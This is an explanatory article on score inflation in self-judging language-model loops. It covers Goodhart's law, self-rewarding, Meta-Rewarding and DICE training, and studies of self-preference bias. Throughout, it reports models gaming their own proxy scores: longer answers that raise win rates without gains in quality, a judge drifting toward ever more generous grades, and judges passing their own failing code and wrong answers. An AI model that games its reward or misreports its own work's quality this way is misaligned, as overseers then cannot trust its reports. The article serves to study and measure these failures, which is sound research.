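# Score inflation when language models optimise against their own judgements

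## What it means for a language model to optimise against its own judgement

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model first trains on existing text, which teaches it to continue a passage. Later stages teach it to answer questions and follow instructions, and these need some signal of which answers are good. For the early chat models, people supplied much of that signal by writing sample answers or choosing the better of two.

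Human judgement is expensive, and Yang, Xerri and colleagues point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) that it may carry little information once a model performs as well as the people assessing it. A growing number of methods therefore have the model assess its own answers. A self-judgement is any score, verdict, vote or confidence value that a model produces about its own outputs. It serves as a proxy score, a number that stands in for the quality people want, and like any judgement it contains errors. When optimisation raises the score by more than it raises quality, the excess is score inflation. Detecting it requires an outside measure, a measure of quality that the optimised model does not produce, such as correct answers, program tests, human ratings or a separate judge.

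### The loop

The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem or a request for advice, and samples several answers, which differ because each token is a random draw. It then scores the answers. The scores change either the model's weights or its next draft, and the loop repeats. Yang and colleagues describe the weight-changing version as three operations in sequence, generation, reward and optimisation, with the updated model generating the data for the next cycle. Features that score highly in one round are therefore more common among the answers scored in the next.

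The type of update depends on the type of score. If the scores filter answers, the usual choice is fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers token by token. If they rank answers, developers can use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against those of a reference model, often the model as it was before the update. If each answer has a numerical score, reinforcement learning can use it as a reward and make high-reward answers more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that in current practice fine-tuning teaches format and basic instruction-following, preference training mostly shapes style, and reinforcement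 learning with verifiable rewards improves performance where a program can check the result. The model's own judgement can replace the human rater in preference training, as it does in self-rewarding training, and the checking program in reinforcement learning.

Optimisation can also leave the model's weights unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the model samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. In self-revision, it criticises a draft and writes another. A developer can also use scores to rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that all these methods can exploit the same scoring error: if a scorer rewards length without checking correctness, training makes answers longer, selection keeps the long ones, and prompt edits add requests for elaboration. Wahi describes a production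 system in which one edit to the instructions, which adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Verdicts, agreement and confidence

The most direct form of self-judgement is a written verdict. The model reads its own answer and gives a grade or a yes or no, or it reads two answers and picks one. A model that does this is called a judge, whether the answers are its own or another model's. Verdicts work for any kind of text, including essays and advice, but only if the model can tell good answers from bad. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that this limits their use with smaller models, and that models can be biased towards their own outputs.

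Agreement methods score answers without having the model read and assess them. The model answers one question many times, a program counts the final answers, and the samples that match the most common one earn the reward. Confidence methods use token probabilities instead, so an answer scores well if the model assigned high probability to its tokens or had few serious alternatives at each step. According to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, agreement methods assume that consistent answers tend to be correct, and confidence methods assume the same of confident answers. Both assumptions can fail. Samples from one model are not independent, so a vote can be nearly unanimous and wrong. Confidence is a reliable signal only if it is well calibrated, meaning that how sure the model is matches how often it is right, as the survey *Self-Improvements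 in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) cautions. He and colleagues leave general self-rewarding methods out of their analysis, and findings about votes or confidence do not necessarily hold for written verdicts.

### How researchers measure a gain

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, has an answer key with the correct final numbers, and coding benchmarks run each program against tests. A request for a cover letter has no single correct answer, so chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a judge. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed reference model's. Gains are measured against a baseline model or method, often the same model before training.

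Lambert observes in *Lecture 9* that preference training reliably raises scores on judge-scored chat benchmarks, but that the gains do not carry over in proportion to real use or to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the adage. Two of them explain most of what can go wrong when a model selects outputs by its own scores or learns from those scores.

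One effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, is selection for lucky errors. If a score is quality plus noise, the top-scoring answer is probably good, but noise has probably raised its score too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate may not be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

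The other is exploitation of a systematic error. In their extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a scoring model that learned from data in which longer answers were always better, and so keeps rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The error can also lie close to the model's ordinary behaviour. Wahi points out that a scorer may already misjudge some common answers, and optimisation then only has to make those more common. An error that is the same for every answer does no such harm, because a judge that adds one point to every score still ranks the answers correctly.

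Gao and colleagues also measured the effect. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a language model adapted to output a score) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The proxy score, given by the smaller models, kept rising, while the large model's score rose and later fell. Lucky errors with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution cannot produce that fall, because with such errors expected quality always rises with the score. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant.

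### The best of four answers

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a standard normal distribution. The judge's error on each answer follows the same distribution, independently of quality, and the score is quality plus error. The model writes four answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The sum has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03. The expected score of the pick is therefore 1.03 × 1.41, or about 1.46. To find how much of that is quality, multiply by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, a rule that Gao and colleagues derive for the normal case. Here the share is one half, which makes the pick's expected quality 0.73 and its expected error also 0.73. More candidates raise both equally:

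| Answers sampled | Expected score of the pick | Expected quality | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The answers do improve, but only by about half as much as their scores. A benchmark whose judge repeats the model's errors on the same answers shows a gain of 1.46, while one with independent errors shows 0.73 on average. The first benchmark matches the self-assigned score because both contain the same errors, so the match doesn't confirm the larger gain.

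The even split depends on the equal variances, and the steady rise in quality depends on the shape of the errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the case of normally distributed errors benign, because quality keeps rising with the score threshold even though the correlation between score and quality among the top answers shrinks towards zero. When errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more frequent than under a normal curve, a very high score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from outstanding quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether further optimisation becomes useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, large errors fall mainly on poor answers, and expected quality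 sinks to its minimum as the score threshold rises. Which case applies to a given judge has to be determined empirically, which is hard because nobody observes quality and error separately.

### Why a systematic error survives repetition

Averaging reduces random error. If the judge in the example scored each answer four times, with a fresh error each time, and took the mean, the expected score of the chosen answer would be 1.15, of which 0.92 would be quality. Random error also does not build up over rounds of training, because a model cannot learn to reproduce errors that have no cause in the text.

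A systematic error is caused by something in the text, so scoring the answer again repeats the error, and training on the favoured answers teaches the model to write more of whatever triggered it. Suppose one answer in ten ends with a confident sentence that adds nothing, and the judge always ranks such answers above the rest. If the judge picks the best of four answers, its pick contains the sentence whenever at least one of the four does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the model learns to match its own picks, 34% of its answers have the sentence after one round, 81% after two and more than 99% after three. The scores rise, but the quality of the answers doesn't change. Real judges are less consistent, which slows the process without reversing it.

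New outside information can interrupt the build-up. Developers who train on human feedback can collect fresh comparisons every round and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate from their fitted curves that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting a fixed amount of optimisation into k such rounds improves final quality by an amount proportional to the logarithm of k, though it does not reduce lucky errors. A loop that relies only on the model's own judgement has no equivalent correction.

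*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) documents a case in an actual model. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an openly available model, answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its answers without an answer key, and was trained by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. In a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key but was otherwise the same, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out, so ignorance does not explain its mistakes as a judge. Judges from other developers made the same error. Google's Gemma accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the last round of training and 92% after it, so a benchmark with Gemma as its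 judge would have shown progress where there was none.

The suppressed reasoning makes this an extreme case. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and when the model reasoned step by step and began at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 9 percentage points. But Zhou found the same pattern without any training. When a smaller Qwen3 model chose the best of 16 of its own programs, the gap between its pass rate and the true rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. If the errors in the model's judgements had been independent and normally distributed, half of the gain in score would have been a gain in quality.

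Testing on new prompts does not expose over-optimisation. Lambert contrasts it with overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model scores well on new examples too, because the fault is in the measure. An outside measure also needs to test the model under conditions that the loop has not used. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots and driving systems, separates a judge's error on the loop's own data from real gains that fail to transfer. Even a judge with no errors on the loop's own data would have kept 8 of the 15 updated driving policies that did worse in an unfamiliar city. Each policy that a loop keeps then collects the next round's data.

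Studies of self-judging loops compare up to three measurements of the same model. The first is the score the model gives itself, which the loop optimises. The second is a benchmark score, which may come from an answer key or from a judge that makes errors similar to the model's. The third is an outside measure, which the optimised model does not produce.

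## Self-rewarding training and the gains first reported for it

Developers who train a language model on human preferences often fit a reward model to those preferences and then keep its weights fixed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues argued that this limits progress, because a fixed reward model cannot improve along with the model it trains. They proposed having one model write answers and grade them, so that each round of training could improve both. Most later work on self-rewarding training either follows their procedure or tries to fix it. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, applies the same rounds of training to individual steps of reasoning.

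### The training loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, which they called M0 before any fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on two small datasets to produce M1. The first held 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection. The second held 1,630 worked examples of grading. Open Assistant includes human rankings of answers but no written grades, so the researchers had a model trained only on the first dataset write justifications and scores, and kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

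M1 then produced the training data for its successor. For each new prompt, the procedure was:

1. M1 samples four answers.
2. M1 grades each answer three times, and the average of the three grades becomes the answer's score.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
4. DPO trains M1 on the pairs, which gives M2.

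M2 went through the same steps to produce M3. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

The grading prompt awards up to five points, one for each of five criteria. The first is for relevance, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth is for a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer in the style of an AI assistant, and the fifth for an expert, engaging answer with nothing unnecessary. None of the criteria mentions correctness, and two favour fuller coverage.

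The model's grading depended heavily on the wording of this prompt. Before any training on grading examples, the model ordered pairs of answers as people had 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with a prompt that described five quality levels and asked for one of them. Without the grading examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round, and the resulting models improved much less. The contrast between good and bad answers was also necessary. When Yuan and colleagues simply fine-tuned on 11,254 answers with perfect scores, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

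### Help from people and other models

The training loop relied on input from people and other models. People wrote the seed answers and supplied the rankings behind the grading examples. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model that Meta had already tuned on more than a million human annotations. Comparisons by Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, helped determine when to stop each round of DPO. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the current version's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous version.

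The model's own grades determined the training pairs, but a round could be stopped once Claude 2, acting as a separate judge, no longer found the answers improving. The reported gains therefore come from self-rewarding training with an outside check. Claude 2 is also a language model, however, and may have shared some of the trained model's preferences, including one for long answers.

### What the first results support

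| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The AlpacaEval win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, doubled in two rounds, while the answers became 2.3 times as long. GPT-4 clearly came to prefer the later models' answers, but the figures don't show whether this was because the content was better or because there was more of it. Yuan and colleagues reported only the raw win rate, since the length-controlled version of the benchmark came out later that year. In their direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M3 to M2 in 47.7% of cases and M2 to M3 in 12.5%,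 but these results have the same problem.

The gain was smaller on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks the answers to multi-turn questions. The score rose by 0.47 from M1 to M3. A model fine-tuned on the human-written answers alone had scored 6.85, slightly above M1, and M3's gain over that model was 0.40. Scores improved less on maths, coding and reasoning questions than on those about writing, role-play and the humanities.

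On tests with answer keys, the two self-rewarding rounds mostly lowered accuracy. M3 did worse than M1 on seven of the nine tests reported, including GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, and suggest that the Open Assistant prompts had little to do with the skills tested. They also point out that several of the multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge, are scored on the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so they do not measure the written answers that training was meant to improve. This does not apply to GSM8K. M3 was still 7 points ahead of the fine-tuned baseline there, but that lead came from M1, and the self-rewarding rounds reduced it.

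The last row of the table is the best evidence that the judge improved. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% before it was trained on grading examples. That training added 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added another 3.0. However, the test set consisted of answers from Open Assistant. During the self-rewarding rounds, the judge graded M1's and M2's own answers, which were getting longer, and no one measured its accuracy on those.

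Yuan and colleagues also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves. Three of them compared each model's answer with the baseline's without knowing which was which, and the majority decided. Later models had a larger advantage over the baseline, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. This is evidence that people liked the answers more, but the sample was small, the judges had a stake in the result, and they could still have been influenced by the length of the answers.

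The authors called their findings preliminary. They noted that length is known to correlate with estimated quality and that this needed more study, "in our results in particular". They left open whether reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) could occur in their set-up, and acknowledged that using language models for both the reward and the evaluation might require deeper analysis than they had done.

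### Meta-Rewarding

The first fix for self-rewarding training addressed both response length and the model's judging. Wu, Yuan and colleagues proposed it in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and later at a peer-reviewed conference. They reasoned that self-rewarding training levels off because it never trains the model to grade, so they added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own gradings.

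They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and first fine-tuned it on grading examples built from Open Assistant, as before. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and graded each one 11 times. The meta-judge then took the answer whose grades varied most and compared its gradings two at a time, in both orders. A rating system like the one used for chess players turned these comparisons into a ranking, and DPO trained the model to prefer the top grading to the bottom one. The first two of the four rounds trained the model on both gradings and answers, and the last two on answers alone.

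The length rule applies when the model builds its preference pairs. Suppose the best of the seven answers scores 4.8, the worst scores 2.8, and the tolerance is 0.4, meaning 40% of the distance between those two scores. Answers scoring at least 4.0 then count as top answers, and the shortest of these becomes the preferred one. Answers scoring 3.6 or less count as bottom answers, and the longest of these becomes the rejected one. With a tolerance of zero, the rule has no effect.

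The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, rose from 22.9% for the original Llama model to 39.4%. Self-rewarding training with the same length rule reached 35.5%. Fine-tuning on grading examples had already raised the rate to 25.5%, and the table shows both methods from that point on.

| After | Length-controlled win rate: self-rewarding | Length-controlled win rate: Meta-Rewarding | Judge's agreement with people: self-rewarding | Judge's agreement with people: Meta-Rewarding |
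| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Average answer length stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout, so longer answers do not explain these gains, though they might explain those of Yuan and colleagues. Other features that raise a judge's scores could still explain these gains. Wu and colleagues tested the answers on three benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4 and none with an answer key. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points for each.

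The size of the meta-judge's contribution is uncertain. The two methods were only 0.6 points apart after round 3. Most of the final gap opened in round 4, when neither method trained the judge and the length rule had a tolerance of 0.4 for Meta-Rewarding but 0.1 for self-rewarding. Before round 4, the self-rewarding runs had not used this rule, and their only length control was a cap on preferred answers in round 1. Raising self-rewarding's tolerance to 0.3 in round 4 brought its score to only 35.8%, which suggests that the round 4 setting does not fully explain the gap. Wu and colleagues did not report a self-rewarding run that used the stronger settings from round 2 onwards.

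The judge's agreement with human rankings peaked after round 2 and then fell back to its starting level, while the win rate climbed by almost 7 more points. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) acknowledged in its preprint that the improvement was "not sustained" and that the judge had become little better at evaluating answers it had not written. The conference version omits both remarks. On answers from the original Llama model, the judge's agreement with GPT-4, used in place of human raters, was 64.5% after four rounds of Meta-Rewarding and 64.4% after four rounds of self-rewarding, which does not train the judge.

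The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher grades, choosing the more generous of two gradings 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices made the judge more generous. Its average grade for answers from the same original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. The grades bunched near the maximum of 5, and Wu and colleagues report that this made good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

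### DICE

A second fix does not use written grades. After DPO, an answer's score can be the probability the trained model gives it divided by the probability the reference model gives it, so answers that preference training made more likely score higher. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this score to rank 16 answers per prompt, trained on the best and worst, and repeated the process. They called the method DICE.

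The raw score strongly favoured length: in the first round, preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character:

score = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model) − α × length

Here β is a constant from DPO. An automatic search sets the penalty α so that preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. The second safeguard is replay, which mixes in some of the preference pairs from the model's original DPO training. These pairs come from UltraFeedback, which the paper describes as human preference data, although GPT-4 produced its ratings.

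Two rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a version of Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues had tuned the method's settings on AlpacaEval 2, which favours the method there. They also checked the mixing proportion on Arena-Hard, using a judge from another developer, Mistral, and the same proportions worked best. Arena-Hard scores rose from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama.

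Most of the gain depended on the length penalty. In a single round on Zephyr without the penalty or replay, the raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 15.4%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate reached 18.9%. Doubling the penalty shortened the average answer to 876 characters, but the length-controlled rate fell to 14.4%, so short answers were not better in themselves. Replay added less than 2 points to the best result for either model.

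A third round undid most of the improvement. Zephyr fell to 14.0% and Llama to 20.6%. Results also declined in a version of the experiment that used written grades, where Llama finished below its starting point. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts every round contributed. CREAM, a related method, is designed to stabilise later rounds by making the model's rankings more consistent from one round to the next.

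### Later tests with answer keys

Two groups repeated self-rewarding training as a baseline for their own methods and tested the models on more than chat. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds on two versions of Mistral 7B. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. Each row below compares the model before the first round with the model after the last.

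| Re-run | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (Zhou and colleagues) | 16.1% → 28.4% | 23.5% → 24.0% | 1,549 → 2,871 | 49.4% → 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B (Zhou and colleagues) | 6.4% → 7.2% | 10.7% → 10.7% | 965 → 1,192 | 35.4% → 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues) | 6.0% → 19.7% | 8.7% → 19.9% | 1,324 → 1,882 | 53.0% → 55.0% |

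The first row shows the same pattern as the original paper, but with an adjustment for length, which Yuan and colleagues lacked. The raw win rate rose by 12 points, and almost all of that rise disappeared once the benchmark controlled for length. Zhou and colleagues write that self-rewarding training "may introduce a false improvement" because of length bias. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not rise.

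Length does not account for all of Llama 3.1 8B's improvement. Its length-controlled win rate more than doubled, and its accuracy rose on all four outside tests, though by much less than the 11 points it gained from the chat judge. Accuracy rose by 2 points on GSM8K, about 1 each on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 2 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the model solved three more than before.

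The chat answers may have improved even though GSM8K scores stayed flat. Both groups trained on general instructions, not maths, and Zhou and colleagues also used a low learning rate, which they cite as one reason GSM8K and MMLU scores barely changed. Their own method trains only on pairs where the model's written verdict and its DPO-based score agree. It raised Mistral 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, but GSM8K scores stayed just as flat. Human ratings of the chat answers would be a more direct test, but neither group reports any.

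There is less independent evidence on the proposed fixes. Zhou and colleagues tried a DPO-based score similar to the one in DICE on Mistral 7B. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.7% to 14.2%, which was higher than with written grades, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 37.5% to 37.7%. Neither group tested Meta-Rewarding. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the time and resources to combine it with their method.

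Both groups trace the weak results partly to the preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B's written grades on a standard test of reward models. In pairs where its two grades differed, the model picked the better answer about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the Instruct version did so about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that preferred and rejected answers grew more alike, which left DPO with less and less to learn from. The gap between their scores from a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. Pairing new answers with poor ones from the original model restored the contrast and raised the win rate to 29.4%. Replacing the self-judge with AutoJ-13B, a separate model built for grading, also improved results, though the 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ did about as well as the self-judge. A separate judge does not always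 help. When Wu and colleagues used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to choose the pairs, the first round produced no gain, perhaps because that model favoured long answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists spurious rewards, bias and poor calibration of the judge as general weaknesses of self-reward methods.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) derives mathematical guarantees for a self-rewarding loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to its answer. This reward measures the model's confidence and is a different signal from a written grade.

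When a model trains on maths problems, irrelevant prompts can't explain a small gain on a maths test. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), DPO on pairs chosen by the model itself raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Pairs chosen by a strong judge raised it by 7.7 points, and random pairs lowered it by 0.1. On GSM8K, the model's ranking of its answers had a slight negative correlation with the strong judge's. DPO is less affected by a bad ranking because it uses only the best and worst answers. A training method that learned from the full ranking reduced accuracy to 55.4%, compared with 69.3% for DPO on the same model's judgements. The gap between self-judgement and a stronger judge was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 84.1% on GSM8K with its own verdicts and 84.4% with those of a 30-billion-parameter judge.

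## How models misjudge their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answer in 75% of comparisons isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better 75% of the time. Early studies often reported this raw percentage, which can make a strong model look biased when its answers are in fact better.

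Subtracting the wins a judge deserved from its total wins still gives a misleading number, because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70% of pairs and worse in the other 30%. If it picks its own answer in 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, it chooses itself in 75% of all pairs. That is only 5 points too many, but it comes from 12 points of undeserved wins minus 7 points of deserved wins that it missed. Many recent studies therefore look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse, and count how often the judge picks it anyway.

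### Separating bias from quality

For maths, multiple-choice questions and code, an answer key shows which answer is better. Open-ended tasks need a substitute, usually a set of judges that wrote neither answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while these uninvolved judges put the rate at 54.5%. By that measure Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though its figure was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave it on the same pairs. The uninvolved judges are imperfect. They agreed with human raters on only 74 of 100 pairs, and any bias that all three share, such as a preference for longer answers, would be counted as quality.

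Researchers can also compare how a judge treats its own answer with how it treats another model's answer of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 prompts, and kept pairs with nearly equal scores. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted the corresponding rate for answers by other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against 42%. Because the baseline averages over many other models, it corrects for judges whose verdict changes with the order but not for stylistic preferences, so a judge that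 prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

### Self-recognition and justified preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed the influential explanation that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Working with news summaries, they found that the better a model could identify its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. But a summary has no single correct answer to check scores against, and the correlation alone does not show that recognition causes the preference.

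In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, multiple-choice and programming problems with answer keys. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When exactly one of the two answers to a maths problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its answer was the correct one 97% of the time.

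That figure is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because a judge that always chose itself would also score highly if its own answers were nearly always correct. Cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer to the correct one.

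### The evaluator-quality control

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate these explanations. They took questions on which the judge and some other models all gave worse answers than a reference model. The judge compared the reference answer with its own answer, and then with each of the other models' answers. They defined self-preference as how much more likely the judge was to choose the worse answer when it had written that answer itself.

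Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including that of Panickssery and colleagues and both of those led by Chen. These are some of the results:

| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
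| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 (maths) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 (maths) | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The first row overturns the conclusion of Chen, Wang and colleagues that small models are the most biased. With the control, the excess is about zero for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Without it, the smallest model overstated its win rate by 41.7 points and the larger one by only 2.1. The smallest model was close to guessing, which gives a model about half the wins and looks like a large bias if its answers nearly always deserve to lose.

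On average, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, though the abstract could be read as saying that 89.6% remained. Only 51% of the earlier results, each covering one judge on one dataset, stayed statistically significant, including 28 of the 54 in the main results.

Results varied widely around the average, and some judges rated their own answers below comparable ones. On MMLU, 7 of 11 judges still favoured their own answers, and the larger Qwen2.5 models did so on most datasets. Some of the largest effects are based on few cases. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's result on MATH500 comes from 20 problems.

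The control also depends on the matched answers being about equally bad, which losing to the same reference does not guarantee. Overall, the judges and the models matched with them had similar win rates (a correlation of 0.85). The match is more doubtful for the news summaries, because GPT-4's were matched with those of newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse. The negative result may only mean that the newer models' losing summaries were better than GPT-4's.

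### Grading against a checklist

Narrower questions might leave less room for bias, as in rubric-based grading, where the judge decides whether an answer meets each of several specific criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own and one another's answers this way. They used IFEval, whose instructions (such as "no commas") a program can check, and LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a hidden test that the submitted program had to pass. Their main measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models.

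On LiveCodeBench, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. But it wrongly judged that its own programs had passed 38% of the tests they failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Part of the gap arises because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and a second strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's, with wide margins of error. The effect was much weaker on IFEval, where 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1 but only two ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1.

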